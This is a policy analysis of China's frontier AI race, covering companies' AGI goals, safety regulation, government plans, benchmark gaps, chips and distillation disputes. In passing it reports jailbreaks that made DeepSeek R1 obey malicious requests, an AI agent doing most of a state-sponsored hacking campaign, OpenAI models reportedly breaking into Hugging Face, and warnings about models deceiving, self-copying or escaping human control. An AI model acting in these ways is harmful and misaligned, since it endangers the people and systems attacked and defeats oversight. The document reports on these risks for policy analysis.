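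Liang says DeepSeek will not release a weak version and hold back a stronger one. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports more cautiously that DeepSeek is likely to keep its top models open. As long as it does, rivals that close their models will have to offer something noticeably better.

### What founders say about AGI

Liang made these remarks at a meeting with investors that reportedly lasted four hours. The Chinese outlet Elsewhere collected 52 of them in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) and warned that some wording might differ slightly from what he said. The broad message isn't in much doubt, since Jiang had reported a month earlier that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI to investors.

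Liang compares the path to AGI to climbing stairs. Last year's step was getting models to reason at length before answering, and this year's is agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The next step is continual learning. Liang thinks an AI system can't yet replace an employee because someone has to explain the whole background of every new task to it. After continual learning, he expects a "gradual singularity", in which models can do everything people can, including the research needed to build better models. He expects robots to be the last step.

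He wants the next model to be useful to DeepSeek's developers first and to the public second, because he thinks this is the fastest way to AGI. He said he will certainly reach it if he can keep his team stable.

Liang's claim to be building AGI is more believable because of the money he is willing to forgo. DeepSeek has stayed out of video generation and won't try to build the next super-app. A few people look after its paid service, with no sales staff. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, remarks that technology founders aren't usually known for such restraint. But Liang also says he has no doubt that AGI will be worth a great deal commercially, so waiting could also be good business. DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts like Zhipu's, so outsiders can't check how much of its money goes on research.

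Zhipu sounds just as ambitious. It defines AGI as the sum of human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. In its prospectus, the company describes five stages of development that end in consciousness, and tells investors it can't guarantee the last two. It also wants each model to help train the next. GLM-5.3 helped engineers speed up the system that runs Zhipu's models. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, though it admits that many engineers are still involved.

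MiniMax says it wants AI that can perform "the full range of human intellectual tasks". In the first nine months of 2025, its companion app and video generator brought in about two thirds of its revenue. ChinaTalk observes that Zhipu and MiniMax each define AGI in a way that suits the products they sell, with Zhipu stressing language models and MiniMax stressing sound and video.

Both spend more than twice their revenue on research. That is consistent with a sincere pursuit of AGI, but a company that only wanted to sell coding tools would also have to spend heavily because its rivals catch up so fast, so the accounts don't show which motive drives the spending. They do show that commercial competition alone is enough to keep Chinese companies building more capable models. Anyone hoping that these companies will slow down voluntarily needs to explain what would replace the income they would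 lose.

### Rules about content and rules about capabilities

Chinese companies can lose access to their home market if their chatbots produce prohibited content. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing, among other things, calls to overthrow the state, ethnic hatred and obscenity. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies need official clearance before releasing a chatbot.

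A February 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment's requirements. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

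These are real burdens that apply before release, but most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political speech, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. Controlling dangerous capabilities is a separate task, which requires finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power grid or escape its developers' control, and then deciding whether anyone should have it. The 2024 standard tells developers to pay attention to such dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no pass mark for them.

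The two kinds of control overlap a little, since a filter that blocks forbidden topics can also block a recipe for a nerve agent. The overlap doesn't extend to unreleased models, because the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without the assessment, even though internal use is where Liang expects AI to begin speeding up AI research.

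This may change. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal use. So far this is an announcement rather than a law, and its effect on companies will depend on whether the standards include tests that a model can fail.

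### How carefully the companies test

People who say Chinese laboratories neglect safety usually cite Anthropic's figure that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figure leaves out unpublished tests, which may include assessments that companies carry out for the Chinese authorities. But outsiders can't learn much from tests they can't see, and the tests the authorities require mostly concern content.

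Safety reporting varies even among the best-known models. Meinhardt and colleagues profile four of them. The technical report for Moonshot's Kimi K2 included a section on safety evaluations. DeepSeek added a 12-page safety report when it published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, months after the model's release. Meinhardt and colleagues mention detailed performance results for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, but no safety section.

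Chinese models have mostly done badly in safety tests by outsiders. In the US government tests that Anthropic cites, a common trick got DeepSeek's R1 to comply with nearly all openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's chatbot was openly available in China at the time, so the country's content rules evidently don't require a model to resist that sort of attack. In 2026, independent researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as leading American models in areas that could be misused, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. They also noted that Moonshot had released it without a safety evaluation.

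Zhipu makes the strongest claims to the contrary. It was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to ChinaTalk. It says that before it publishes a model's weights, security teams attack the model and outside specialists assess its most dangerous abilities. It also says that only verified researchers get access to the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. According to Zhipu, it and its partners have used its models to find 2,436 software flaws, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and have been reporting them to bodies such as China's national vulnerability databases.

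If accurate, that is far more than most Chinese developers have described in public. But the account is Zhipu's own, written for shareholders, and it doesn't name the outside assessors or give their results. In the same document, Zhipu boasts that its model beat two leading American ones on a test of cybersecurity skill. Investors and customers reward that skill, and Zhipu can't reliably restrict access to it once it publishes a model's weights.

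## Whether Beijing is racing towards superintelligence

Several Chinese founders say they want to build AGI, and competition would keep them improving their models whatever officials wanted. The Chinese government's aims are a separate matter. Every large country wants better AI, but a government racing towards superintelligence would also prioritise getting there first over other uses of its money, its engineers and, in China's case, its scarce chips.

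### What the plans contain

China's main national plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to get the technology into as many industries as possible. Transformer compares it to Internet+, a similar programme from 2015, and finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out in March 2026 and runs to 2030, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI). "Explore" is a weak commitment, and Chinese planners can write a firmer one when they want to. *焦点访谈* (2026), a current affairs programme on state television, reports that the 2025 proposals for the same plan called for carrying out AI+ in full. Still, the plan does include AGI, and a large programme would also begin with exploration.

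The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Xi (2026) made the same comparisons at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Transformer takes such language as a sign that Beijing thinks of AI as a technology with many uses, like electricity, rather than a decisive weapon, like the atomic bomb. That is probably right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because British steamships helped defeat China in the First Opium War. A Chinese leader can compare AI to the steam engine and still be thinking about military power.

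Officials also measure success in economic terms. Xi told the conference that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were already worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan had set that figure as the 2030 target for the core AI industry. If both phrases cover the same businesses, China met the target about four years early, though no one had built AGI.

### A term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means usable in many settings, and Transformer suggests "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a closer translation. An American who reads "AGI" in a Chinese plan is likely to imagine a machine that can do any office job, but a Chinese official may mean software that handles many tasks instead of one, as an ordinary chatbot does. On that reading, the sentence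 in the Five-Year Plan gives little cause for alarm.

But the milder translation isn't always right. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute with *tongyong* in its Chinese name, argues that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world, so he clearly means more than a versatile chatbot. The term covers both ideas, and the Five-Year Plan's short sentence doesn't make clear which one its drafters meant.

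"Superintelligence" has also become harder to interpret because the US government began calling all AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A Chinese diplomat who uses the phrase from now on may be doing so only out of courtesy to Trump.

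### The case that Beijing is not racing

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals". To him, AI+ looks much like the Party's view of AI six years ago. Graham Webster, who helped translate the 2017 plan, says Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches AGI and opens a new era for humanity. He doesn't find that story in most Chinese discussion. Kyle Chan sees Chinese developers "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", partly because Beijing's policy favours them.

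All three spoke to Transformer, whose article draws on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's research and so is not an independent check on his views. Some of its evidence is easy to verify, though, and the best of it concerns chips. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort to build AGI. Provinces have instead been handing out computing vouchers, which spread the chips among many small companies. If the government were trying to build superintelligence with far less compute than its rival, it would surely first stop dispersing chips this way.

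This is stronger evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project than against a race. Washington hasn't pooled America's chips either, yet American companies are racing each other with their own. The official US commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China did openly propose a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Spreading AI widely makes better use of what China has, such as its factories and industry-specific data. If she is right, China's restraint depends partly on the chip shortage, and its present behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do with plenty of Nvidia chips or equally good Chinese ones.

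### The "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than the others. In a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the passage.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than the title suggests. In another passage, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he says it is "plausible" that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely. He calls it a fiction that Beijing is already trying to gain such a lead.

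He calls it dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese leaders believe that America is racing for permanent dominance, they may decide to race too. Samm Sacks of New America saw a small example in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

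The prediction will be hard to test. If China started a crash programme tomorrow, Ó hÉigeartaigh could say that American rhetoric had provoked it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner could say that he had foreseen it. The timing might help a little, because a Chinese programme that followed an American one would fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's account better than one that followed a technical breakthrough.

### The case that it is racing, or soon will be

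The 2017 plan's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 shows that Beijing wants to come first. But it is little evidence that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence, because China could reach the goal by selling more AI than any other country.

Zhou Li, like some Americans, described AI as a contest in a September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading club. Zhou wrote that the major countries all treat AI as high ground to seize, in defence as well as in the economy, and that the "model race" was escalating and the American lead shrinking. But Zhou's race is about better models and cheaper electricity, and Zhou doesn't present superintelligence as its end point.

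Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the Chinese Communist Party is investing in military technology for ends that clash with America's, including a planned invasion of Taiwan. They see AI as a way for Beijing to gain the power to reshape the world order. They explain China's talk of safety and global rules by arguing that a country that is behind gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

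That may well be true of some Chinese officials. But if Xi would call for safe and controllable AI whether or not he was racing, his speeches aren't evidence for either side, and the case for a race has to rest on what China does.

Dodge and Hochberg's clearest example of military use is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, and about four of the break-ins succeeded. The example comes from a part of the paper that Dodge and Hochberg say Claude largely wrote.

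This is good evidence that Beijing's hackers are quick to adopt AI, but it does little to show that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence, since the hackers were using an American product. Drones, targeting software and systems that help commanders decide faster are also weak evidence of that, because armies buy them to become more dangerous, whatever they think about AGI. A policy of diffusion can include the army. Anyone worried about Taiwan may have good reason to fear that policy, which is a reason to prepare for Chinese drones but much less clearly a reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

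A military race to superintelligence would require different purchases, such as a huge computing cluster reserved for training a frontier model or contracts with a laboratory to automate AI research. Dodge and Hochberg don't describe any such purchases.

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) finds nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish some of their best models, which would be odd for Beijing to allow if it expected those models to decide who rules the world. The reported travel limits on DeepSeek executives and the controls on American investment point the other way.

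Another explanation for the openness is competitive. Dodge and Hochberg think the way China releases free models damages the leading American companies' business. If that is the purpose, the openness should end once Chinese models are ahead and their developers have more to lose from being copied.

Some Chinese companies have very large ambitions for AI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence. Officials know about these ambitions and haven't tried to stop them, but in China, as in America, allowing a company to pursue AGI is different from directing it to do so.

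The hardest argument to answer is that policy may change. Aschenbrenner thinks China has a clear path to putting up a serious fight if the Party mobilises, and evidence about current plans cannot refute this. Beijing could also move quickly, because it can tell private companies whose money to accept and could probably order them to hand over their chips.

Diffusion might even make mobilisation easier. The economist Diana Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. Deploying AI in factories and hospitals means building data centres and training engineers, and the government could later redirect both to a frontier project. So evidence of diffusion isn't necessarily evidence against a race.

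### Whether Xi ordered full speed after Kimi K3

Two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had nearly caught up and that "Xi Jinping just ordered full-speed ahead". Swanson used these claims in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026) to argue against a "bureaucratic AI 'safety' mindset". Swanson doesn't quote or date the order, or give a source for it.

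Xi gave two speeches that month that Swanson might have had in mind. One was to a national science conference on 8 July, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026). Global Times' *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (2026) reports that he used it to urge scientists to "seize the historic opportunity" and speed up progress towards self-reliance. The speech was urgent, but he gave it eight days before K3 came out, and it concerned science and technology as a whole.

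The other was Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the release. He called for AI in every industry. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, and that the faster it advances, the more promptly countries must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. In the Chinese text, he compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

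Xi may have given an order in private or at some other meeting. Swanson's article just isn't evidence that he did.

It is also easy to read too much into the gentler parts of the Shanghai speech. Xi was addressing foreign guests. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and said that AI should not be one country's solo. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, told state television that the speech answered Western talk of a head-to-head contest. But a country that is behind has good reason to object to a monopoly. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026) reported that observers saw Xi's attendance itself as a sign that AI had become part of China's geopolitical strategy. *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm once again?* (2026), in the party newspaper Global Times, both celebrated China's "technological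 catch-up" and said that it belonged to the world as well.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, though the warning about human survival is harder to interpret as mild.

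The warning is one sentence in a long essay and comes after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing's remedies are much milder than the danger, and include sharing tools that detect risks, setting red lines, leaving industry room to experiment, and starting international cooperation with easy subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Qing never suggests slowing down. Jacquesthibs notes that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

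Qiushi's website repeated the passage about human survival on 27 November, so it wasn't a slip. In July the site had already run Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), a commentary on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and uses up the Earth to do it. The commentary treated loss of control as a real risk, blamed America's relaxed approach to safety, and concluded that the answer was better governance and certainly not giving up AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about.

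These worries could push Beijing in either direction. A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence has less reason to build one first. But a government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously is also closer to thinking that whoever starts it will win. The essay is evidence against the assumption, made by people on both sides, that Beijing hasn't thought about superintelligence. Its call for international cooperation fits the less alarming reading, but this is weak evidence because the call is so far only a few pages in a journal.

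### What would give a race away

Some observations would separate a race from a policy of diffusion much better than speeches do.

| What to watch | Sign of a race | Sign of diffusion | How well outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best chips | One project takes a growing share and other companies go short | Many companies and provinces keep their own | Partly: data centres are visible, but what runs inside them isn't |
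| The best models | Officials stop companies from publishing them | Anyone can still download them | Well, unless a company is hiding a stronger one |
| Targets in official plans | More capable models, or AI that does AI research | Use in factories, hospitals and offices | Well, if the plans are public |
| Leading researchers | They stop publishing and travelling | They carry on doing both | Fairly well |
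| Military orders | Large clusters for training frontier models | Drones, logistics and command software | Badly: many contracts are secret |
| Automated AI research | The state directs it and controls the results | Companies use it to sell better products | Very badly |

The visible signs currently point mostly to diffusion. The main exception is the reported travel restrictions. Published tenders can also be informative. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 tenders, which found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had tried to get restricted American chips through cloud services.

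Some signs of a race are easy to misread. A chip shortage at AI companies could mean that the government is taking chips for a secret project, but it could also mean that customers want more AI, which is how Zhipu explains its own shortage. Spending on robots usually looks like industrial policy, but Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both believe that AGI needs a body. If officials came to agree with them, that spending might be part of a race to AGI.

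The last row of the table, AI that improves AI, matters most for superintelligence because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Chinese companies discuss it openly. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the approach "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Outsiders can read the companies' statements and test their finished models, but can't easily find out whether officials have started to take charge of the development work.

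## How far Chinese models trail American ones

In 2026 most careful tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other estimates ranged from a few weeks to more than a year, largely because people were measuring different things.

### What the gap measures

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two ways to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones in time. The first is how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. The second is how long China will take to match today's best American model. People usually mean the first, which needs only test results, while the second is a forecast.

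Either way you have to choose a test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many. It gives each model one capability score, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected result on the test is then

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known results, so doing well on a hard test counts for more than doing well on an easy one.

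The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a rival index, a weighted average of nine or ten tests. According to scaling01, 58 percent of the weight goes to agents and short coding problems. He thinks the index measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general ability.

### Turning points into months

These are some of Epoch's scores, with the two Chinese models in bold. All but the last come from a list Epoch had published by early September 2026, and the last is from Epoch AI (November 2026), *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

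| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |
| **GLM-5.2** | Zhipu | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 |
| **Kimi K3** | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 |
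| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 |

Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a deficit of 7 points equals a lag of about six months. When K3 came out, it was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, a lag of 4.4 months. The dates in the table imply nearly the same lag. K3's score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier.

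In November the two methods gave different lags. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 16.7 points above K3's score. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than 14 months. But American models had first passed K3's score in March, only eight months before Fable 5.2. Converting points to months overstated the lag because the record had risen by 11.5 points in five months, about twice the usual pace.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been 8 points behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A gap that size would usually equal nearly seven months of progress, but the measured lag was four months. A Mozilla report also put the lag at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

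The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent ranges for K3 and Fable 5 overlap slightly, and scores move by a point or two as new test results arrive. Comparing a July model with a November one is also a little unfair, because a country's models fall a day further behind every day until its next big release, then seem to leap forward.

The gap has been steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap always between four and 14 months. That makes it hard to believe DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), which says China went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye".

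### Near parity in July

K3's release persuaded many people that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that rejected the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

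They had some evidence, because K3 went straight to first place in the coding rankings at Arena, a site where users compare two models' work and vote for the one they prefer. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, noted that this put K3 ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 came third, behind those two models.

K3 also did well on a private Artificial Analysis test that is close to real work, in which models sort through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets and other office documents. K3 scored 1543 and Fable 5 scored 1574. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and by the usual formula a 31-point gap means that Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of direct comparisons. But on this test K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 was cheaper on the firm's main index,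 at 94 cents per task against $1.80 for Opus 4.8. K3's cost there was close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about three times that of GLM-5.2.

Moonshot was more modest than the headlines, saying at the launch that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". On the 35 tests for which it published results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Among the 35, scaling01 counted 24 tests of agents or image handling and no serious test of mathematics or hacking.

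### What later tests found

K3 did worst in mathematics and hacking. In Epoch's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was then seven months old.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests of K3's hacking skills by the British and American governments' testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

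K3 was clearly behind the American models at hacking, but it still finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public versions of the American models would refuse requests that K3 accepts, so the scores overstate the gap for an ordinary criminal.

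The gap varies with the task. GLM-5.2 was seven to eight months behind on Epoch's index. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, the British institute found it closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only 4.3 months older, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In the longer network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind when CAISI tested it across several subjects in April.

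In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind American models, with six months as his best guess. Moonshot ran its tests at the most expensive setting, and thezvi expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks. He also noted that K3's preliminary Epoch score exactly matched the earlier trend for Chinese models. On that evidence, K3 was a good model that continued the trend, and the people who said it had caught up had relied too heavily on votes and on tests that many models now pass.

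### The gap in late 2026

In the two months after K3, Chinese companies released little that attracted much attention, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of strong models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) recalls in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that people had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, fourth in the world, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3 had scored 57 in July, but on an older version of the index with different tests. On a hard coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. 佘 wrote that once Moonshot published the weights, the gap between the best open and closed models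 would shrink from 12 points to 3.

The gap had grown by 4 December, when K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes also reported that, on another index, K3.1 Pro had taken only 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model. Both figures can be right, because a company can catch up with one model in three months and still be well behind the newest.

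Epoch's September list predates K3.1 Pro. If the model matched GPT-6 Astra there too, it would score 169, which is 5 points behind Fable 5.2, or about four months at the usual pace. That probably understates the gap, since K3 also ranked much higher with Artificial Analysis than with Epoch. The true gap in late 2026 is likely to be between four and eight months, where eight months is the time from the first American models that passed K3's score to Fable 5.2.

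### Models that laboratories hold back

All these comparisons leave out models that the public can't use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Its own staff had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch's index, close to Fable 5, which the public got in June.

He forecast that Moonshot and Zhipu would each reach that level in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after the announcement. His range for Zhipu was 6.6 to 12.5 months. Counting from February instead would add six weeks to the gap. But he used a preliminary score for K3 that was nearly two points too low, so China may reach that level sooner.

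Chinese companies may also be holding models back, but scaling01 thinks American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety before a release, which could hide about another month of their lead. The gap between released models is what matters to a business choosing software. The gap between unreleased models matters more for the risk of a sudden military advantage, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

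### Chips made, smuggled and rented

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which found that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2 percent in 2027. This comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would add to the American total.

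These figures cover only two companies' output, so they don't measure how much computing power each country can use. Chinese developers also run Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls or under later exceptions, and Huawei isn't the only Chinese chip designer. Anthropic cites another study, which estimates that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, as Anthropic wants. Without tighter controls, the advantage would presumably be smaller.

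Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks, according to Axios. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has good reason to play this down, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News (December 2026) reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. His testimony makes it hard to doubt that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how many chips evade the controls.

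Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, as MiniMax does in Singapore. A count of the chips in China doesn't include this rented capacity.

Several factors may explain why America's lead is only months despite an estimated tenfold advantage in computing power. Smuggled and rented chips may make the true advantage smaller. Chinese engineers also get more out of each chip. Moonshot claims that changes in K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because American companies have already shown which ideas work.

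Computing power still matters after a model is finished, because a country with more chips can run more copies of its models and run them faster. Anthropic expects this to widen the American lead as AI systems take over more of the research.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies offer distillation as another explanation for the small gap. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of distilling American models through millions of exchanges. According to 佘, after K3's release the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency got involved, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop distillation.

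Anthropic has said several times that it traced such campaigns back to Chinese laboratories. It is well placed to know because it can see who uses its models, but outsiders can't easily check its records. The public evidence is more indirect. scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025 the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. He doesn't put much weight on this, because catching up may be easier and because he had picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

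K3's weakness at hacking has also attracted suspicion, as in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable refuses many hacking requests, so a model that had learned mainly from Fable would pick up less about hacking than about ordinary programming, which would explain K3's odd mix of strengths. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on narrow hacking tasks than on Epoch's general index, so Chinese models don't all share the pattern. K3 may also be weak at hacking because it is worse at long chains of reasoning.

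Moonshot denies that K3 copies existing models and credits the jump in performance to its own designs. 佘 lists four of these designs and argues that none could have come from distillation. He adds that distillation can help a company follow others but not overtake them, and that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences.

Moonshot's designs are good evidence that its engineers do original work, but they don't rule out distillation. A company can invent a better design and still train it partly on the outputs of another company's model. K3.1 Pro is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Franzen describes it as K3 with more post-training, the refinement that follows a model's first long round of training on text, and thezvi thinks distillation has helped Chinese companies most at that stage. Moonshot could also have collected another model's outputs before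 defences against distillation improved.

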